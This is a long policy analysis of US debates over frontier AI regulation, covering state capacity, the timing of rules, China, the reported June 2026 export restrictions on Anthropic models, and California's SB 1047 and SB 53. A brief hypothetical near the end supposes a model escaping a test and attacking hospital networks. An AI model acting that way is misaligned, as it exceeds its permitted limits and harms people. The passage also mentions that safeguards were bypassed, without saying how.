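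Hammond thinks AI will push countries out of this corridor. Governments grow or shrink partly according to how easily they can monitor things. He cites a study of the US government from 1817 to 1905, which found that railroads and the telegraph helped the federal bureaucracy grow by letting politicians watch distant officials. AI also makes monitoring easier, but constitutional rights limit how far a liberal government can use it, and private companies adopt it faster. He therefore expects liberal governments to weaken relative to everyone else, and to be tempted by a totalitarian clampdown once they notice. In the last part of *AI and Leviathan*, he predicts that widely available AI will be at least as destabilizing as the printing press, which contributed to civil wars.

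In an interview with Forethought, Hammond discussed how AI could swamp courts and regulators the way hackers overload a website. Suppose a complaint takes a lawyer ten hours to prepare and a court receives 1,000 a year. If AI cuts the work to a few minutes, the court might receive 50,000, and judges who read them at the old speed would fall decades behind within a year. The court could keep up only by using AI too. This is why Hammond wants governments to adopt AI quickly and give up the functions it makes obsolete.

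In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn of a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI for surveillance and an "absent Leviathan" that loses its legitimacy to private groups with powerful AI. Building state capacity reduces the second danger but can add to the first. Cowen acknowledged in a 2020 post that rapid increases in state capacity can be very dangerous. Still, a few hundred specialists who can test AI models wouldn't give a government much new power over its citizens, and they would help it tell a serious threat from a false alarm.

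### The case for acting late

Ball told Wiblin that a democratic government is supposed to respond to the public's impulses. He opposes big steps, though not small ones, until people know more about what AI will be like.

His best example is continual learning, a model's ability to pick up new skills as it works. Engineers might achieve this by letting models take in far more text at once, which wouldn't change the risks much. Or they might build models that rewrite their own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Such a model could effectively become a different one within days of a regulator approving it. Rules written for one design could therefore be useless for the other.

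Ball also thinks a few giant companies are less likely to dominate everyone else if open-source models let anyone build and run powerful AI. An early safety law that made open models impractical could therefore help create the concentration of power that many people fear. He admits that open source might turn out to be terrible, and says that's why he doesn't want to settle the question yet.

Ball makes an exception for well-defined threats. Mathematicians have very good reason to expect that a large enough quantum computer could break today's encryption, so the US government set standards for new encryption before such a computer existed. iPhones already use some of this new encryption. Ball puts biosecurity and cybersecurity in roughly the same category. He would wait on loss of control over AI because it isn't as well defined.

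Wiblin replied that waiting until the last moment risks acting too late. If an agency takes two years to set up, and a danger becomes obvious only six months before it does serious harm, the agency opens eighteen months after the harm. He also argued that lawmakers could learn by passing rules early and revising them each year, as a software company does with its products. The technology will keep changing, he said, so waiting won't bring much more clarity.

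Whether Ball or Wiblin is right depends on how often governments repair bad rules. Suppose a rule written now has a 60% chance of being good enough to prevent a disaster, and a rule written after two years of study has a 90% chance. If nobody can fix a bad rule, waiting is better as long as the chance of a disaster during those two years is below a third. If legislators can fix half of the bad rules in time, the chances of a good rule rise to 80% and 95%, and waiting is better only if the chance of an early disaster is below about 16%. This calculation ignores the harm bad rules do, and counting it would favor waiting.

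Rules can outlive their usefulness. A post quoted on Marginal Revolution says that General Dynamics can build destroyers in San Diego only because its shipyard predates the current rules, and that nobody could get permission to replace it. The last claim may be an exaggeration, but few people would call California's permit system easy to revise.

LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends a compromise that it calls radical optionality. Government would avoid overregulation for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers it might need. LawAI assumes that AI may transform the economy within ten years and that nobody knows how. Ball believes both, so his uncertainty is a reason to prepare as well as to hold back. He could return to the public choice argument and answer that an agency with emergency powers will find a reason to use them. The case for waiting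 is much weaker without that argument.

### Restraint and China

Cowen argued in 2023 that slowing down would let China catch up. His column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, published in The Free Press in March 2026, develops the point. It opposes two drastic measures, nationalization and the moratorium on AI data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for. According to TBPN Digest, Cowen accepts that AI can help with cyberattacks, surveillance and biological weapons. But he thinks great powers have always competed over military technology, and that the United States would face comparable threats from space weapons or hypersonic missiles anyway.

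He also sees an advantage in the rest of the world using American models. In *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Long Game, he described the smartest AIs as very Western and called this arguably the biggest soft-power victory in history.

The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. If each country most wants to race while the other holds back, and most fears the reverse, then each will race whatever the other does, and American restraint gains nothing. But suppose both governments fear losing control of AI so much that each would rather hold back if the other did. Then each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and American policy can influence China's.

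Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows which description fits better. China restricts its own companies, at least for political reasons. Hammond noted in 2023 that China's draft rules required security reviews for chatbots and banned content that "subverts state power." Those rules protect the Communist Party and don't show that China would join a pause for safety. Chinese developers also learn from American models and research, so faster American progress speeds up their work.

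The strength of the rivalry argument also depends on the kind of restraint. A moratorium could use up the whole American lead. If companies had to let the government test each model for 30 days before release, every release would come up to a month later, but the delays wouldn't add up, since researchers could build the next model in the meantime. The tests would therefore use up at most a sixth of a six-month lead. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that American superiority in AI is useful at the margin but doesn't justify abandoning the cost-benefit analysis applied to every other technology.

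### The restrictions of June 2026

In spring 2026, President Trump postponed the signing of an order on AI oversight because he worried that it would weaken America's technological lead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) reports that he signed a similar one less than two weeks later, on June 2. The order, Executive Order 14409, set up a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting."

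Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two models anyway, under a different legal power. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and a more restricted consumer version, Fable 5. Rasser reports that security researchers at Amazon had found a way around the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive had told the treasury secretary. Within about a day, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to provide the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not block foreign users in real time, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), so it withdrew both models worldwide.

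The legal basis was doubtful. The government cited a 2018 export control law, but the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued on June 23. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request.

The Commerce Department lifted its order on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the conditions required Anthropic to search for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. These conditions may do some good. But according to *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026), weaker models with the same vulnerability had been available since October 2025, so withdrawing the new ones did little to contain it. Weeks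 later, the government still hadn't officially explained why it had imposed or lifted the restrictions.

Ball called the June 12 order "simply cartoonish" and said that federal policy over the whole period had gone from "implausibly libertarian" to "increasingly draconian and opaque." On June 26, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that the supposedly voluntary program had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a license. By then he had an interest in the matter, because Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) had reported eight days earlier that he was moving to OpenAI, the company whose model the government was holding back.

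People with the opposite sympathies agreed with much of his criticism. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a writer who had backed every serious attempt at AI oversight condemned the export controls as the least accountable tool the government had. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the order slowed the most safety-focused lab without making anyone safer.

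### Distrust vindicated, or rules put off too long?

The events of June strongly support the argument about state capacity. The government couldn't tell a new danger from an old one, and it chose a remedy that shut out Americans as well as foreigners. The events also fit the public choice argument fairly well. Officials stretched a law on exports to cover chatbots, much as Ball feared they would stretch a law on AI safety. Personal hostility may have contributed too, since the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and a senior Pentagon official had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive a liar.

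But no new AI regulator was involved. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and the administration opposed AI regulation in principle. The optimists had largely got the legal situation they wanted, and it didn't protect the companies. A frightened government used its existing powers, which had no published standard, required no evidence and offered no quick way to appeal. Rasser and Bailey both conclude that the country needs a proper process, and the events of June support that conclusion more than they support having no rules.

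The rivalry argument also gives officials a reason to restrict AI. If it is a weapon in an arms race, they will naturally want to keep it from foreigners, as the June 12 order tried to do. In March, Smith responded to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon with Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. Around the same time, Cowen linked to a comment that an industry that compares its product to nuclear weapons shouldn't be surprised when the Defense Department believes it. Cowen had predicted in 2023 that talk of doomsday would bring in the national security establishment, and talk of an arms race with China could easily do the same.

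A law that set out an orderly process might not have prevented any of this. The White House had disclaimed mandatory licensing only ten days before the Commerce Department demanded a license, and officials that impatient might have bypassed a statutory process too. A law would help only if it also limited the use of other powers, such as export controls. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) makes the related argument in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and needs guardrails of its own. Optimists and safety advocates could both support such limits.

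Cowen came closest to predicting what happened. In March he wrote that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than the government, whichever party is in power. But he warned that a government that feels it has no control "will lunge and take over the whole thing." He therefore wanted permanent but limited interference, useful enough to improve safety and visible enough to reassure officials. He accepted nearly everything the optimists say about government but still concluded that some regulation is better than none.

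The evidence for the lock-in argument is mixed. The export order lasted only 18 days, which is a quick correction for a government. The informal licensing system lasted longer. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration still hadn't published its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Companies can challenge a rule in court or lobby Congress to amend it, but both are much harder when the rule is unpublished.

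## What did the newsletters argue against state frontier AI bills?

The optimists' newsletters argued over the wording of California's SB 1047 for most of 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7 to make the developers of frontier models guard against catastrophes. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. The action log on FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, lists ten amended versions, so a criticism that was accurate in February could be wrong by August.

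### What the bill required

The first version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, and any model that performed about as well as one trained at that scale. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, explains what developers would have to do.

Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability was the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or cause harm on a similar scale. A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model.

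A developer that could rule this out certified so, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the other duties. Other developers could still train their models unless an unreasonable risk remained, but they had to protect the models from theft, be able to shut them down, follow a written safety protocol, and certify their compliance every year, also under penalty of perjury.

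The bill changed a lot over the summer, partly because Anthropic proposed amendments in a letter to Wiener. The table compares the April 16 text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) with the text the California Legislature passed in August.

| | April 16 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs |
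| Main duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities or adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Signed statements | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division, which could charge fees | Attorney General, plus a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
| Maximum fine | 10% of development cost, 30% for repeat violations | The same shares of computing cost, and only after harm or an imminent threat |
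| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Every year from 2026 |

### The campaign

Ball argued in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a post on Hyperdimensional, that the first version of the bill would force every AI developer to put precaution first and would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models." He later called it his first Substack post to attract significant attention.

In April, Cowen gave the argument a much larger audience by publishing *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* on Marginal Revolution. Ball asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had to guarantee, at the risk of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes.

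Will Rinehart, who wrote the technology newsletter Techne, joined the critics in May. In *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024), he counted 31 AI bills before the state legislature and thought SB 1047 increasingly likely to pass. After the state Senate passed it that month, Chau campaigned against it in a post on From the New World, making his case in a sentence, then a paragraph, then an essay. He also listed articles by other critics, including some from the R Street Institute, where Thierer works, and the Foundation for American Innovation, where Hammond works.

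On the other side, Mowshowitz went through nearly the whole bill in his *Guide to SB 1047* that August. He called it the best light-touch bill anyone was ever going to get. He also complained that many of the loudest objections were to clauses that legislators had already removed or that had never existed.

### Guarantees under penalty of perjury

Ball wrote in February that a developer who turned out to be wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. In April he told readers by email that developers had to "guarantee" that their models had no hazardous capability. Chau wrote that the bill would imprison developers who failed to predict how people would use their models.

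The bill did contain a perjury clause, but these descriptions of it were wrong even then. Perjury in California means willfully swearing to something one knows to be false. State law also covers a person who swears without qualification to something they don't know to be true, so an executive who signed without testing risked a perjury charge. An executive who made an honest mistake after careful work did not face the same risk. By March, the bill treated a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model.

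Developers didn't have to guarantee safety, because they could train under the safeguards instead. On April 16 the Senate made even the initial assessment optional by changing "shall" to "may." Ball and Chau were right that every covered developer would eventually sign a statement under penalty of perjury, but a developer that used the safeguards would swear only that it was complying with the law.

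The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, according to the marked-up text on CalMatters. Chau acknowledged the change in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, but wrote that the bill would still fine researchers enough to bankrupt "any individual or small company." Few individuals or small companies spend $100 million on computing for one model. For a model with that computing cost, the fine for a first violation would have been at most $10 million, and only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. However, a court could have added damages, which had no cap.

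Ball and Chau also exaggerated what the bill counted as harm. Ball had GPT-4 write a phishing email to the staff of an imaginary wastewater plant, and in his later message he suggested that the bill might well cover such a case. Chau imagined an AI that writes a harmless introductory email to which a criminal adds a link to malware. Neither example fits the definition Ball had quoted in February, because a criminal can easily write an email without a frontier model. In the same message, Ball also put the damage threshold for autonomous crimes in the tens of millions of dollars, when it was $500 million.

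Ball's objection about timing was stronger. Developers can roughly predict a model's benchmark scores before training it, but not everything it will be able to do, so a certification at that stage would have rested partly on guesswork. The final text moved the main safety assessment to after training but before the developer used or released the model.

### Open models

An open model is one whose weights anyone can download, modify and run. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Ball and Chau thought the bill would make such models nearly impossible to release.

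In the spring they had good reason to think so, at least about the most powerful models. The April text defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies of a model on all computers in the possession of "a person," not just the developer. A cautious lawyer could have read it as requiring the developer to switch off copies on other people's machines. Ball's claim that the bill would outlaw *all* new open models was still an exaggeration, because most of those models fell far below the thresholds.

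The final text required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled, so by late August it was wrong to say that the shutdown clause banned open models. Mowshowitz points out that this limit effectively exempts open models from an important safety rule, since nobody can shut down the copies outside the developer's control.

A weaker form of the objection survived. Suppose a company spends $150 million training a model and publishes its weights. Another developer spends $2 million on extra training that removes the safeguards, then uses the modified model in a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage. The original company could be liable if it had failed to take reasonable care and its model had materially enabled the attack. If the second developer had spent $12 million and used enough computing power, the second developer would have been responsible for the modified model. A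 company with a closed model faces less of this risk because it can watch for misuse and cut off the users responsible.

Ball called the amended bill "a kind of purgatory for open models" in *SB 1047 is Amended*. Mowshowitz doesn't deny that the bill might stop some releases, but he argues that a company shouldn't publish a model's weights if doing so would negligently risk a catastrophe. By August, he and Ball disagreed less about what the bill would do than about whether open models had become dangerous enough to justify it.

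### The regulator

Ball warned in February that the Frontier Model Division's fees could become an implicit tax on AI. The bill's April text limited the fees to the reasonable cost of running the program. By August, he worried mainly that interest groups would pressure an office without enough expertise. Chau complained of "unelected bureaucrats" who could change the standards at will.

Chau had a point about the standards. The April text required developers without an exemption to "implement all covered guidance," including guidance from the division. The division could thus have created new duties without a vote of the legislature.

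The August amendments abolished the division and sent most of its reports to the attorney general. Mowshowitz regarded the objection as moot, while Ball and Chau said the division effectively survived as the Board of Frontier Models. Each side was partly right. The Government Operations Agency, which housed the board, would still have issued guidance and written rules for auditors, but developers would only have had to "consider" the guidance. As Ball feared, courts might have given that guidance a lot of weight when deciding what counted as reasonable care.

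The board would also have been open to political influence. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members and legislative leaders the other four, and whoever appointed a member could have removed them at any time. But the board couldn't have licensed models or blocked their release, so interest groups would have had little to gain from influencing it. Nobody can test Ball's prediction because the board never existed.

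### Small firms

In February, Ball noticed that the bill covered any model that performed like one trained with 10²⁶ operations, however little it cost. This was his strongest point, because AI developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same performance, so a rule that at first covered a few very large companies would later have covered startups too.

If the cost of matching a given model falls by two-thirds each year, a model that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost about $3.7 million to match in 2027. A startup that matched it would have had to comply with the bill. A developer could claim an exemption if its model was less capable than another exempt model, but the startup would still have had to prepare a certification under penalty of perjury.

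Legislators had fixed this problem before the August amendments. A reader told Ball so in the comments on Hyperdimensional, and Ball agreed that the bill "has been improved a great deal." The final version covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing, plus modified versions that cost more than another $10 million. No agency could lower those amounts.

Mowshowitz concluded that the bill would directly affect almost no startups. Even for covered companies, he expected the required audit to cost less than $500,000, or half a percent of the computing cost of the cheapest covered model. He accepted that startups could suffer indirectly if the bill kept a large company from releasing an open model that they wanted to build on.

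Chau also claimed that the bill would permanently entrench the largest companies. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they stood to gain from it, though they might have misjudged their interests.

### Vague standards

The criticism that held up best was that nobody knew what the bill would require in practice. Ball wrote that it demanded compliance with safety standards that "simply do not exist." Even under the final text, a court could consider the quality of a company's safety protocol, but that would not settle the case, so a company could follow its protocol faithfully and still lose.

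Mowshowitz replied that reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and that companies could already be sued for failing to meet it. He thought the alternatives were worse, because strict liability would punish careful companies too and a government checklist would amount to prior approval. This is a good answer to the complaint that the standard was unusual, but engineers still wouldn't know how much testing is enough.

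Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, used a comment from Alexander's blog to illustrate the problem. Courts sometimes judge a precaution by whether it costs less than the probability of an accident times the loss. If the loss is $100 trillion and p(doom) is 10%, the commenter argued, the law could require any precaution costing up to $10 trillion. That figure is too high because it assumes one precaution would remove the entire risk. A precaution that lowered the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $1 billion. Even so, a court that took the risk of extinction seriously could demand a great deal. In practice, judges would have compared a company's protocol with those of its competitors, which would have kept the standard closer to existing industry practice.

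Rinehart faulted Mowshowitz and Alexander for reading the bill as rationalists rather than as lawyers. His example was a clause on uniform prices for computing power. Mowshowitz had thought it banned things that were already illegal, but Rinehart recognized it as rate regulation, which has a long and unhappy history in telecommunications. Legislators deleted the clause, and Mowshowitz welcomed the change. Rinehart also argued that the bill probably violated the First Amendment and the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, but no court had the chance to decide.

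In August, Ball raised another legal problem: developers might have to give California classified results from tests they had run with the federal government. The final text largely dealt with this. Its safety duties didn't apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and the whole act gave way to federal law.

Ball accepted that if AI had become dangerous enough, the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to respond. But he didn't believe it had, and he thought policy should respond to known facts rather than predictions, including his own. Mowshowitz answered that people can act only too early or too late when a technology is improving exponentially.

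### The veto

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21, and the Assembly passed an amended version 48–16 on August 28. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. The bill had lost support in the Senate even though the amendments had weakened it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using a model in a risky setting, and that its approach was not based on evidence about where AI was heading.

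Newsom's reasons differ a good deal from the newsletters' arguments. He didn't mention perjury, open models or a politicized regulator. He wrote that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, while Ball had wanted to wait for evidence. Newsom also wrote that California might have to act alone if Congress didn't, but Ball and Rinehart both thought such risks were a federal matter.

Alexander told the supporters' side in *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* on Astral Codex Ten. He found Newsom's veto message insincere, since critics had demanded guarantees that the bill would leave small models alone and supporters had gladly given those guarantees. He wrote that, on a generous reading, Newsom wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models. Alexander objected that terrorists who modified a model to make a weapon would be unlikely to obey California's rules about uses.

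### What the newsletters changed

The newsletters influenced other critics. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, cited an op-ed by Ball on its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, and repeated the claim about perjury. Chau referred his readers to Ball for a list of the August changes.

Their influence on the bill's text is harder to establish. The amended bill dropped the performance clause, the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, which Ball had attacked. But Anthropic had also asked for the division's removal, and Ball credited its letter with many of the August amendments. Anthropic also had more to offer Wiener, because it might support the bill if he amended it, while Ball thought the bill was fundamentally flawed.

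There is no good evidence that the newsletters influenced the veto. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made similar arguments by June in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024). The firm and the startup incubator Y Combinator each sent an open letter with hundreds of startups. Some Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, including Zoe Lofgren and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi. Lofgren objected that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary and the evidence for it was thin, which is closer to Newsom's reasons for the veto than most of what Ball or Chau wrote.

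Alexander quotes an article about another argument, that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, made this argument in Fortune. Pelosi cited her, as did members of Congress in a letter. Li had founded a startup that Andreessen Horowitz backed.

Alexander suspects that donors mattered most. He singles out the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. But his sources are anonymous supporters of the bill, and he writes only that Conway "apparently" lobbied against it, so this explanation is unproven too. Public opinion probably doesn't explain the veto, because Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on.

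### SB 53 and the softer response

After the veto, Ball urged safety advocates not to join unions and campaigners against misinformation in a general movement against AI. He suggested breaking SB 1047 into pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements, and predicted that serious work on any one of them would produce something sensible.

Newsom convened a working group whose leaders included Li. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group's 2025 report mostly recommended policies like the ones he had vetoed, but did not seriously discuss liability. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes as a pared-back successor to SB 1047.

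SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists what they must do:

- Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, and follow it.
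- Publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved in them.
- Send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.
- Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report them. Legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The law doesn't require a shutdown capability or create a Board of Frontier Models.

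In early September 2025, Ball told Transformer he was roughly 75% confident SB 53 would become law by the end of the month. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after his veto. Ball doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risks would do much for the average American's trust in AI companies, but said that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." He also called it a "victory for reasonable voices," according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also favored the law, but said its value would depend on how the state carried it out and whether it kept the definition of "frontier" up to date.

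The main reason for the change is that SB 53 largely avoids what Ball had objected to in the earlier bill: unclear liability, a political regulator and the threat to open models. It also resembles what he had proposed after the veto. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of the law turns practices that big companies already claimed to follow into legal duties, so the added cost is small.

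Disclosure also fits the view that policy should respond to known facts, because it produces some of them. An optimist who thinks the evidence for catastrophe is thin has little reason to let companies keep their risk assessments secret. There was also a political reason to support SB 53, which was a narrow law. Ball had warned that safety advocates might turn to broader and harsher laws if they couldn't get narrow ones.

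The industry's opposition softened less. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but the Chamber of Progress still opposed it. Transformer reports that lobbyists were now complaining about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators partly met this request by letting the state designate federal rules that meet certain conditions.

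### New York and the fight over preemption

New York's legislature passed a frontier bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, described it that October as similar to SB 53. New York governors can ask for amendments before they sign a bill, and MultiState thought this could bring the act closer to SB 53 and weaken the complaint about a "patchwork" of state rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

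Opponents of state laws have looked to Congress for a more complete solution. Ball and Rinehart argued in 2024 that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks, and Thierer has long wanted Congress to override state AI rules. Mowshowitz agreed that a federal law would be better in principle, but saw no hope of Congress passing a comparable one soon.

In 2025, House Republicans first tried to preempt state AI laws without setting federal safety rules. They put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December, President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so only Congress or the courts could settle the matter.

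Later proposals offered more in exchange. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. The draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

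*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger proposal that Senate negotiators were considering by September. It would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. SB 1047 included a duty of care too, but California would have needed a court order to stop a release. Optimists who helped defeat SB 1047 in the hope of a single national standard may therefore get one that is stricter than SB 1047.

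In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed copying California's law at the federal level, which others would have accepted. It wanted a federal law to let agencies set binding safety standards and to give the public recourse against companies that release unreasonably dangerous models. It also worried that a federal version would go out of date, which is a smaller problem in California, where legislators pass hundreds of bills a year.

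Congress hadn't passed a federal standard by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm gains, though she thinks a federal standard has become possible. SB 1047 never became law, and most of SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. California's first annual summary of safety incidents is due from the same date, so there is little public evidence yet of what companies have reported under SB 53.

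## Which safety measures do the optimists accept?

Ball asked AI companies to be more open about safety a year before he supported SB 53. He has since designed most of the measures that optimists accept, while Hanson, Smith and Cowen have each backed one or two. Nearly all of these measures give people information, make companies pay for harm, or make society harder to attack. Hardly any would let an official stop a company from building or releasing a model.

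### What companies should publish

Five days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Ball said on the Lawfare podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) that one part of the bill, transparency about safety plans, was "just a good idea in general for the industry." Published plans would also have made the vague duty of reasonable care easier to apply, because a court could have compared a company's plan with those of its competitors.

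Later that month, Ball wrote a joint proposal with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast. They had disagreed about SB 1047 and still did. Their article, TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), asks for four things, which companies could do voluntarily or under a law:

- A company tells the public when it first sees a major new capability in a model, as its own safety plan defines one. A federal office could release the news without naming the company.
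- It publishes the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow.
- It publishes its safety case, meaning its explanation of why its models will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. It can black out trade secrets.
- The law protects employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks, with the final text of SB 1047 as a starting point.

Ball and Kokotajlo were worried about secrecy. A company could build a system that could change the world, with only its staff and a few senior officials knowing about it, and an uninformed public might pass foolish laws or fail to pass necessary ones. The two could agree on this without agreeing about the risk from AI, since each presumably expected the published facts to support him.

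But nobody would have to approve a safety case, so a company could publish a poor one and carry on. Companies also decide how much detail to include. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 25% for describing its governance. The company's framework lists the stages of a decision but gives too little detail about which bodies take part, and readers need that detail to know who could halt a release.

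Employees can fill some of these gaps if they feel safe enough to talk. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and so sees the cases that go wrong, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI show the risks of letting the companies supervise themselves.

### Licensed private regulators

Ball's most ambitious plan, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would create a market in regulation. A government commission would license private organizations to write safety and security standards. An AI developer could choose one of these organizations, meet its standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that others cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

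Ball offers this trade because he thinks lawsuits are a bad way to deal with the misuse of a technology that people can use for almost anything. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and asks whether the seller of the water should be liable for everything anyone does with it. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would set the first real safety standards through a series of unusual cases.

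The comparison with phones is weaker than it looks, because a phone company doesn't normally listen to its customers' calls, while a company that runs a closed AI model can check requests and refuse the dangerous ones. Ball himself includes monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards his system should encourage.

Suppose a developer would spend $10 million a year on certification. Once every five years, a criminal uses its model to do $200 million of damage to a hospital network, and the victims have a 30% chance of winning in court. Lawsuits cost the developer an average of $12 million a year, so it gains by joining. If such attacks happened only once a decade, the average would be $6 million, and it would stay out. A voluntary system therefore works only if lawsuits are a serious threat. It may also miss the companies that most need an audit because they underestimate how dangerous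 their models are.

Once the developer is certified, the hospitals can't recover anything from it as long as it behaved properly. They can sue if it told the auditor it was monitoring for misuse when it had switched the monitoring off. They can also sue if its own model escaped from a test and attacked them without any customer's involvement, because Ball's protection covers only misuse by others.

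Ball responds to the objection that developers will pick the laxest regulator with an example. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lenient regulator, and B's badly supervised model causes a major harm. The commission then revokes the regulator's license, and both companies lose their legal protection. A therefore has a reason to avoid lax regulators and to care about which other companies use its own.

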